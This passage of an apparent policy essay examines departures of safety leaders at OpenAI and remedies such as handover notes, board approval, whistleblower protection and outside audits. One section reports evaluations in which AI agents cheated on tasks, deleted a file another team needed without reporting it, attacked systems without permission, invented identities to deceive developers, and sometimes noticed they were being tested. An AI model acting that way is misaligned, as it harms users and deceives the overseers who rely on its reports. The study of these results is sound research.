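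That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise an outsider's estimate from 20% to only 23%. Even a surprising exit by a director was therefore weaker evidence than the quiet exit in the example. Safety leaders work full time on the dangers in question and should know more about them than a part-time director knows about the accounts, so their exits may well be stronger evidence, though nobody has measured how much stronger.

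The study also gives a good reason to ask which departures were predictable before counting them. When the leader of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group steps down after a one-year term, that should hardly change anyone's opinion. More strangely, exits from the Preparedness post are predictable too. Its heads have stayed seven and a half months on average, so at the constant rate of leaving assumed earlier, a head has only about a 20% chance of staying another year. None of the three heads' exits would count as a surprise by the 75% test. After the second or third short tenure, outsiders learn little from another exit, but they still need an explanation for why OpenAI can't keep anyone in the post.

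Fahlenbrach and colleagues also asked whether departures caused the trouble or directors left because they saw it coming. They looked at the deaths of 124 directors, much as the study of finance chiefs used sudden deaths. If losing a director caused bad events, such events should have become more common after deaths as well. They did not, which suggests that the departing directors had anticipated trouble, although with so few deaths the test could have missed a modest effect. In the same way, a safety leader's departure can be a warning about a lab even if the lab runs just as well without them.

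Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bar-Hava and others, which found that directors generally do not give their true reasons for leaving. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to do so mentioned worries about their personal liability and reputation. Share price reactions in the Taiwanese study of audit chiefs suggest that investors discount official explanations too.

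These findings support scepticism about the personal reasons that many people have given for leaving OpenAI. They are less useful for interpreting protest resignations. A director who wants a seat on another board has good reason to leave politely, but a safety leader who criticises a famous lab may gain readers, donors and job offers, and so could be tempted to exaggerate problems as well as to hide them.

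### Other reasons for leaving

A few days after Superalignment closed, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that departures should be treated as warnings. OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, so it was arguably the best place in the world to work on alignment. Salib argued that people who sincerely feared AI would give that up only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting their work. Salib also argued that the departures were not explained by the team having become unnecessary, because Ilya Sutskever and Leike were such strong engineers that they could have moved to equally prestigious research at OpenAI instead of leaving.

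Salib's argument is good against the idea that the two were protecting an obsolete team, but weaker against the possibility that a rival lab drew Leike away. Leike was working at Anthropic within weeks, where he could also study advanced models with plenty of resources, so he gave up much less than Salib supposed. A rival's offer doesn't explain why Leike wrote that he had reached a breaking point, but it does explain why he could leave so quickly. If the field had only one large lab, a dissatisfied researcher might have stayed another year.

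Burnout, too, is often an innocent explanation. Safety staff at a lab that releases models every few weeks may want a rest even if management listens to them. But if they are exhausted because the lab gives them too little time or too few people to test each model, their exhaustion is a symptom of a weakened risk function. Robinson's account of OpenAI fits this second kind of burnout. An outsider who reads that someone left to recover should ask how many people did the same work before and after the departure.

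The planned stock market listing probably explains some of the exits in summer 2026. Axios reported that Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, left after medical leave, around the same time as the chief revenue officer and several people with safety posts. If OpenAI's sales and operations leaders were leaving as fast as its safety leaders, the safety turnover may not need a safety-specific explanation. Kokotajlo's estimate that 47% of the AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 would be more informative if anyone had published a figure for the rest of the company over the same months.

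One of Axios's sources thought the company was overdue to remove weak leaders. If a safety leader was removed for that reason, the departure was a good sign. An outsider who saw a 20% chance that the lab was weakened would lower it to 11%, assuming such a removal is half as likely at a weakened lab as at a sound one. But Axios did not identify the source or specify whether the remark covered the safety leaders, and executives who had pushed out a troublesome objector would probably describe the departure the same way.

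### Is Robinson a reliable witness?

People who leave have their own interests, and readers of Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* argued about his. Some quoted by 凤凰网 wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. A commenter on Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money in AI and could now say what he liked about it. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was "mine alone".

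The complaint about money is partly fair. If Robinson had already earned enough to live on, he was risking less than Kokotajlo, and his resignation is weaker proof of sincerity. But that wealth would also have made it easier for him to be honest, because he didn't need another job in the industry. People with a mortgage and no savings may see the same problems and keep quiet. Readers could judge this better if leavers disclosed their shares, especially if they still owned stock and would lose money by damaging the company.

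People who know the person leaving have better evidence. In a Mastodon post, Matias (2026) described Robinson as among the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and thought others should take notice if such a person had given up on fixing a problem from inside. A friend's praise is weak evidence for strangers, but the claim that Robinson is pragmatic matters because outsiders learn little from the resignation of someone who resigns over every disagreement. Robinson had stayed for three and a half years.

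In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), Josh Marshall, who is sceptical of both AI's boosters and people who predict catastrophe, considered whether Robinson might be the reliable narrator he had been looking for. Robinson came from policy research rather than Silicon Valley, and said he was sceptical of both groups too when he joined OpenAI in 2023. By the time he left, he could no longer dismiss the arguments about catastrophic risk. Someone who starts taking those arguments seriously while working at a lab is a more persuasive witness than someone who arrived already convinced.

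Marshall also suspected that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions, and he thought he noticed this when Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". If Robinson had absorbed OpenAI's view of how powerful its models would become, he might overestimate the danger. But he is unlikely to have learnt from OpenAI that it was being careless, and he saw 12 launches at close range. His account of the rush to launch therefore deserves more weight than his forecasts.

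### Turnover and how OpenAI's models behave

If turnover in safety leadership does serious damage to a lab, the damage should eventually show in its models' behavior. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results that seem to point the other way. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. OpenAI has the best-documented safety turnover of any lab, yet its GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested.

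The scenarios resemble office work more than catastrophes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 was 1.2% to 7.8%, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much less certain than its lead over Grok.

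This is good evidence against the simple claim that a lab whose safety leaders keep leaving must produce badly behaved models. It doesn't show that turnover is harmless, because OpenAI might have done as well or better with stable leadership. Outsiders also can't use these rates to compare labs with high and low turnover, because they know so little about who has held the safety posts at Google DeepMind or xAI.

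Models from the same lab also differ too much for turnover to explain the ranking. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training methods and model size probably matter far more than how long the head of safety has held the job.

There is also a conflict of interest. Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI, and Google's newest models were among the best in its test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Still, a test by a company with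 no tie to OpenAI would be more convincing.

Other testers have reported worse results. Forkast reported that months earlier, METR had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. If that test and Gray Swan's measure roughly the same thing, OpenAI went from the worst result to the best within months while its safety leadership was changing, so turnover is a poor explanation for either result.

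The tests may not measure the same thing, though. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the original GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked systems without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, and even created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model would attempt, not what a customer would see. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had never tried to access forbidden systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

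Even if every tester agreed that the cheating rate was low, that would also be only weak evidence of a healthy risk function. Customers dislike agents that delete their files, so a lab has a commercial reason to reduce cheating whether or not anyone listens to its safety leaders. The risk function matters most for dangers that don't reduce the lab's sales.

Gray Swan's misuse tests come closer to those dangers, because most victims of a biological weapon would not be the customer who asked for help with it. Single attempts to get around the safeguards on biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. OpenAI's staff evidently still build safeguards that compare well with Google's. But an attacker would presumably try more than once, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found such safeguards weaken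 under sustained pressure.

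## Which remedies protect a safety post when its holder changes

Outsiders learned of most changes in OpenAI's safety leadership from leaked memos, reporters and a LinkedIn page. A bank, an airline or an investment fund would have had to record some of those changes, put others to its board and report a few to a regulator. AI labs could adopt most of these rules without waiting for a law. Some would help a lab retain knowledge, some would make it harder to remove a person who objects, and some would let outsiders check what had changed. All have drawbacks, and a determined lab could get around any of them.

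### Handover notes, deputies and overlapping terms

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named people answerable for particular parts of a financial firm. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, a bank must take all reasonable steps to give incoming senior managers the information they could reasonably expect to need when they start. That includes unresolved rule breaches and concerns that regulators have raised. In its guidance, the regulator also asks for a view on what to deal with first, and for judgement and opinion as well as facts.

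The outgoing leader's opinions would be the most useful part of a handover note at an AI lab. A head of preparedness could write down which thresholds were rough guesses, which test had looked reassuring before a failure, and which incomplete tests management had agreed to treat as exceptions. Writing this might take a week or two, but the legal risk is a bigger obstacle. A written admission that nobody trusted last year's biology result could turn up in a lawsuit, so lawyers will press for a blander note, which would still satisfy the handover rule. A leader dismissed at an hour's notice won't write one. Labs could prepare for sudden dismissals by having safety leaders update their notes every quarter.

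A deputy can explain what the note leaves out. OpenAI had something close to this in 2024, when Tejal Patwardhan ran the Preparedness team from day to day under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. A lab would have to pay a second senior salary, and OpenAI advertised the top job at more than half a million dollars a year before equity. A deputy is also only a short-term safeguard. If deputies leave at random after 10 months on average, the chance that one is still there at the end of a four-month search is 67%, but it falls to 37% if the search takes ten months. And a deputy who is never invited to the meetings where executives decide on launches would know how the tests work without knowing why anyone overruled the results.

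Committees can stagger their members' terms instead, so that newcomers always serve beside existing members. The US Federal Reserve Board does this with seven governors on 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. But many governors leave early and presidents sometimes leave seats empty, so the real overlap is smaller than the design suggests. A lab's committee would have the same weakness, and staggered terms would also make a complacent committee slower to replace.

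### Recorded reasons and safety cases

Two sets of AI rules already require labs to explain some changes to their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 30 days to publish any material change, with a justification. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated their frameworks. A new safety leader can use these records as easily as an outsider can. They take little work to produce, but a lab can call a change immaterial or give a reason too general to explain it. They also cover only changes to the framework, whereas a successor will often want to know why the lab made an exception to a rule that stayed the same.

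Stelling and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For an AI model, the argument usually rests on one or more of these claims: the model can't take a dangerous action, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and would review each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.

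A good safety case helps preserve institutional memory by showing which claims depend on which others. In the earlier example, a lab accepts a model's hacking skills because monitors read its reasoning. If a later model hides some of its reasoning, a successor can see from the safety case that the old argument no longer works. Without the safety case, a successor who knows only that the cyber risk was judged acceptable may carry that conclusion over to the new model.

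Safety cases can also help a new leader to object, because they can require a good argument before work goes ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes formal checkpoints at which development stops unless staff have made an affirmative case for continuing. The proposal is for a project run by the US government, but a company could adopt the same rule. It would particularly help an interim leader, who could point to a missing argument instead of proving that a model was dangerous.

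Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the installation can run, whereas OpenAI accepts its own safety cases.

In the best-known failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. It also found that years of cuts and reorganisation in the defence ministry had weakened its oversight of airworthiness. So a safety case may be least reliable after the people who would have questioned it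 have moved on, which is when a lab most needs it.

### Board approval before a removal

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in its 2015 principles that a bank's board or the board's risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, along with other changes to the position. If the officer is removed, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Part of this is binding in the EU, where a bank can't remove the head of its risk management function without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, and the head must be able to go straight to that board when necessary.

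The words "other changes" matter most for AI labs. OpenAI moved all three of its heads of preparedness to other work inside the company, so a rule that covered only dismissals would not have applied to any of them. A good rule for a lab would cover reassignment, a new reporting line, and any cut in what the leader may test or delay. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is the natural body to approve such changes, since it can already halt a release.

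Requiring the board to approve a safety leader's removal involves directors in staffing decisions, which they may make slowly or badly. Management could evade the rule by making the job unpleasant until the leader resigns, because a board can't refuse a resignation. It could also appoint someone agreeable from the start, and would have more reason to do so if removal were difficult. A board that approves removals therefore needs to approve appointments too, and it should interview anyone who resigns.

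The Basel principles also depend on the bank having a supervisor to talk to. That supervisor has seen the bank's files for years and may know the risk officer personally. An American AI lab has no regulator with that kind of relationship, though the EU's AI Office or the US government's model evaluators could develop one. For now, a lab that adopted the Basel rule could carry out only the part that falls to its own directors.

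### A direct line to the board

American mutual funds give their compliance officers more protection than most banks are required to give theirs. Since 2004, a fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, has had to approve the chief compliance officer's appointment, pay and removal. The officer also has to meet the independent directors at least once a year without management in the room. Control over pay matters because a safety leader with the right to go to the board may rarely use it if the executive they would be complaining about decides their bonus.

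One private meeting a year would be too slow for a lab that releases models every few weeks. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send the president and other top officials intelligence about imminent threats. Messages go to all the recipients at once and take priority over other traffic. In its first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A lab's version could be as simple as an address that sends messages to every member of the board's safety committee, without any executive being able to filter them.

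Speed won't help if nobody has to answer objections. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a dissent channel that resolves objections as well as recording them, with a surrogate to argue for dissenters who want to stay anonymous. The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, and officials who use it are supposed to get a substantive reply, but the reply seldom changes policy. A lab could easily defeat such a channel by politely acknowledging each objection and launching the same day. Requiring the committee to answer in writing before launch would make that harder, though it would also occasionally delay a launch over an objection that turns out to be wrong.

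### Protection for whistleblowers

A safety leader can also go outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) named whistleblower protections among the main ways to learn more than developers choose to publish. SB 53 followed three months later. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes safety leaders and most of their staff. Developers may not punish them for reporting that the lab has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior at the company.

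Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must meet a difficult standard and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 shows the limits of SB 53's protections. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so a researcher who shares confidential information with METR has less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general the same thing. This gives cautious staff a reason to say little to the outside experts best able to understand their concerns.

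The law's threshold for danger is also high. A tester who thinks that rushing an evaluation has somewhat raised the chance of a mistake may not be able to call that a specific and substantial danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would lower a similar threshold in federal law to a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would lead to more false alarms and more disclosure of secrets that a lab has good reason to keep.

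Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblowing directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also covers public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have not acted in time. It is less clear how much the directive helps someone employed in San Francisco. In Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections and mandatory outside audits, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. But a coalition letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), listed audits among its minimum demands and whistleblower protections among the "other important measures".

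This kind of protection mostly helps an organisation learn about serious wrongdoing. It does much less for ordinary dissent, such as an argument over whether a test needs another week, because a lab can comply fully and still stop inviting a persistent dissenter to meetings.

### Notice of who holds the post

A scheduled US airline must have a director of safety, and it must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if the post changes hands or becomes vacant. The same rules apply to its directors of operations and maintenance, chief pilot and chief inspector. The notice takes little effort to send and doesn't give a reason, so it protects the privacy of the person leaving. But it goes to the regulator, and passengers may never hear of it.

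Mutual funds have to publish how long their officers have served, and usually list the chief compliance officer in the same table. A lab could adapt this by adding a line to each system card naming the person who led the safety review and the date they took the post. If the post was vacant at launch, readers would then see that without having to search for it. The easiest way for a lab to evade this would be to name a committee instead of a person.

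The US Justice Department asks a similar question, but only after someone suspects a crime. Under its guidance, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company, and how severely, should consider the quality of its compliance programme, including the turnover rate among compliance staff. That gives a company a reason to keep good records, but it could also lead the company to keep weak compliance staff because replacing them would look bad.

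### Making companies report a disagreement

A listed American company has four business days to report certain departures on Form 8-K. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the circumstances. The director can then add a letter agreeing or disagreeing with the company's account. When a company changes its auditor, it must report significant disagreements from roughly the previous two years and ask the old auditor to confirm or dispute the company's account. But if a chief financial officer leaves, the company need only report the fact and the date.

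Under securities law, a company must explain much more when it loses someone whose job was to check on management than when it loses an ordinary executive. A safety leader is more like an auditor than an ordinary executive. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI in autumn 2026, the company would have had to give its account of any disagreement behind the dismissals, with the researchers' reply attached. Instead, the public got a statement, a letter and several press reports that dealt with different points.

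Disclosure would also make a quiet departure more reassuring, which would benefit labs with nothing to hide. In the earlier example of 100 labs, eight weakened labs and 24 sound ones had a quiet exit, which raised the chance that such a lab was weakened from 20% to 25%. Suppose that four of the eight quiet leavers at weakened labs and three of the 24 at sound ones had a real disagreement, and that a form reveals all seven disagreements. Only four weakened labs and 21 sound ones would then have a quiet exit, so the chance that such a lab is weakened would be only 16%.

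That gain disappears if people aren't honest on the form. If half of the disagreements stay hidden, a quiet exit implies a 21% chance of disagreement, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it. Directors could always avoid the 8-K rule by giving another reason, and the studies of departing directors described earlier suggest that they often do. Managers can avoid it by keeping disagreements out of writing, which would also weaken the lab's own records. A narrower question might produce better answers. A lab could ask each departing safety leader whether they had an unresolved objection to a particular launch, test or safeguard. The board's committee would see the full reply, and the public would see only a yes or no.

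### What AI labs have to disclose now

No AI law or code in force in December 2026 seems to require a lab to give notice when a safety leader changes. The EU's code requires companies to define who is responsible for managing severe risks and to give those people enough resources. They must also send the AI Office any update to their frameworks within five business days. A company that abolished a safety post described in its framework could therefore have to notify the office, but it would not necessarily have to do so if the post changed hands or stayed vacant for a long time.

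SB 53 similarly requires large developers to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their frameworks, and it bars them from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a lab's framework said that a head of preparedness reviewed every launch, but nobody had held the job for six months, the lab could be violating the law. A lab that never mentioned the post would not face this risk, so the law gives labs a slight incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

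Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. A framework that doesn't describe the post can hardly specify what happens when it is empty. Labs could easily improve this. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would score 75% on governance overall, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap is wide because other industries offer ready precedents.

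A stock market listing would help a little. American rules require a prospectus to identify executive officers and other employees who make significant contributions to the business, such as research scientists. OpenAI or Anthropic might decide that its head of safety qualifies. After the listing, though, the rules that require companies to report officers' departures on Form 8-K would apply only to a few top executives. A head of preparedness two levels below the chief executive almost certainly would not be covered.

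The newest commitments come from the White House accord of September 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies later agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January.

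Those dates have nothing to do with who leads the team or how long that person stays. A company could form a team on 30 December, lose its leader in January and still have met the deadline.

### Outside auditors

Auditors could check most of the other remedies by asking to see the handover note and finding out whether the deputy attends the meetings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to governance records and staff interviews as well as to the models. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed.

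Two of the paper's ideas are particularly useful against turnover. One is to combine regular audits with extra reviews after major events. The paper's examples are new releases and serious incidents, but a safety leader's departure could easily be added. The other is to list the assumptions behind each finding and let the finding lapse when they stop being true. An auditor might conclude that a lab's launch reviews are sound as long as someone with the power to delay a launch compares the risks across all subjects. If that person left the post, the lab could no longer cite the audit until it had shown who had taken over. This would give management a commercial reason to fill the post quickly.

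Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole organisation. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An auditor hired by 31 December will therefore work at a level where a lab determined to mislead it probably could.

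The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal AI rules because it relies on evaluations and third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. This is a serious objection to an audit that certifies that a model can't help to build a weapon. Labs could begin with audits of the risk function, where the objection is much weaker because checking whether a post is vacant, or whether anyone answered an objection before a launch, takes no new science.

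Companies usually evade an audit by choosing a lenient auditor, which is easier when they pay for the audit themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want a public body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. In a field this small, cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who understand a lab's safety work well enough to audit it, because they have recently worked there. Audit firms also lose staff, and the study of American accounting firms described earlier found that offices with high turnover missed more problems.

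### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government staff inside the labs. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

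External evaluators who worked with a lab for several years could preserve knowledge that it would otherwise lose when its safety leaders left. They could also strengthen a new or interim leader, who would find it easier to ask for a delay if a government tester had seen the same result. The lab's management could not reassign these evaluators or set their pay.

But the evaluators would depend on the lab's staff to tell them where to look, and a lab could swamp them with documents or hire them away. OpenAI's advertised salary for a head of preparedness is several times what a senior civil servant earns, so the evaluators might leave even faster than the safety leaders. Permanent access also makes it harder for evaluators to stay detached. Critics have often said that bank supervisors who work inside large banks come to see things the bank's way.

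Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would also not apply for 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. At the rate OpenAI has changed its heads of preparedness, the post could change hands twice before an evaluator arrived. Congress may also pass something weaker. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, concludes that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. The labs are trying to shape the outcome too. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) judges a draft bill circulated by Anthropic to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

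### When protecting the post does harm

All the remedies that protect a safety leader's ability to object also make the leader harder to remove, and some safety leaders deserve to be removed. Suppose that over several years managers at various labs propose removing 20 safety leaders, 12 who object effectively and eight who do the job badly. Boards that block half of the removals without much thought would protect six good leaders and keep four bad ones. Boards that can usually tell the difference might protect nine good leaders and keep two bad ones. The case for board approval depends on whether directors know enough about AI safety to judge the leader's work, and whether they hear from anyone other than the executive who wants the leader gone.

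A fixed term limits the damage from choosing the wrong leader. A lab could require board approval to remove a safety leader during the first two years, after which either side could end the arrangement without giving a reason. Two years is a long time to keep a bad leader at the current pace of AI development, but it is more than twice as long as any of OpenAI's heads of preparedness had stayed in the role by July 2026.

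Candour is harder to protect. Recorded reasons, safety cases and disclosed disagreements help successors only if they are honest, and people write less honestly for a larger audience. A lab can partly solve this by limiting what each audience sees. The successor and the board's committee could see the full handover note, the auditor could check that it existed and covered the right subjects, and the public could learn only that the handover had taken place. Writers would still be somewhat cautious, because courts can order a company to produce private documents.

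Critics of safety rules worry that organizations will comply only on paper, and evidence from banks supports that worry. The American law that required banks to appoint chief risk officers did not make them measurably safer. A rule that requires a power to be used is harder to satisfy on paper than one that only requires the power to exist. An auditor can ask for the dates of a safety leader's last five contacts with the board and what the board did after each, rather than whether the leader may contact the board. If the leader made no contact in a year with a dozen launches, the right exists only in the document.

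### The Preparedness vacancy under these rules

OpenAI's 2025–26 vacancy is a useful test because its dates are known fairly well. Quiñonero Candela gave up the post on about 24 March 2025, and Dylan Scandinaro took it in February 2026.

| Remedy | What it would probably have changed | What it would not have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handover note | Scandinaro would have had his predecessor's doubts and open promises in writing | The note would have been ten months old |
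| Deputy | Someone could have taken over in March | A deputy might have left before February |
| Board approval of changes to the post | Directors would have had to discuss spreading the work across several teams | They might well have agreed |
| Direct access to the board | Useful only if the right passed to a stand-in | An empty post has nobody to use it |
| Whistleblower protection | Very little, since a vacancy is not in itself a catastrophic danger | SB 53 was not in force until January 2026 |
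| Notice within 10 days | A regulator would have known by about 3 April | The length of the vacancy |
| Disclosure of disagreements | Probably nothing, as no disagreement is known | |
| Length of service in system cards | Every launch for ten months would have shown the vacancy | Whether the tests were any good |
| Outside audit | Someone independent would have checked who had taken over each duty | OpenAI could have ignored the findings |

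Notifying a regulator of the change would have been the least burdensome of these remedies. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework three weeks after the head of preparedness stepped down. A regulator notified by 3 April could have asked, before the revision came out, who was now responsible for it.

A time limit might have had a larger effect. The 12-week rule in Britain's regime for senior managers lets a stand-in cover an unexpected gap for that long without the regulator's prior approval. Under a similar rule, counting from 24 March 2025, OpenAI would have had until 16 June to name a proper successor or explain why it no longer needed one. Either step would have shown whether the company was looking for a new head or had decided to manage without one, which is still unclear. But a deadline could also rush a company into appointing someone unsuitable, and OpenAI might have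 missed the chance to hire Scandinaro.

These remedies might not have made any model safer. In July 2025, while the post was empty, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards that its framework required. It had never applied that level to a launch before. The company said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. So the Safety Advisory Group and the remaining staff could still reach a cautious decision without a head of preparedness. An audit might have found that they were doing the work well, which would have given outsiders less reason to worry about the vacancy.

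These rules would be harder to apply to the changes of July 2026. OpenAI divided the preparedness work among subject leads and named no new head, so there may be no vacancy to report, no successor to brief and no removal for a board to approve. A lab can avoid any rule tied to a job title by abolishing the title. It would be safer to tie the rules to duties, such as comparing the dangers across subjects or recommending that a launch wait, and to require the lab to name whoever performs each one. OpenAI would then have had to state in August whether Saachi Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or somebody else was responsible for looking at all the risks together.
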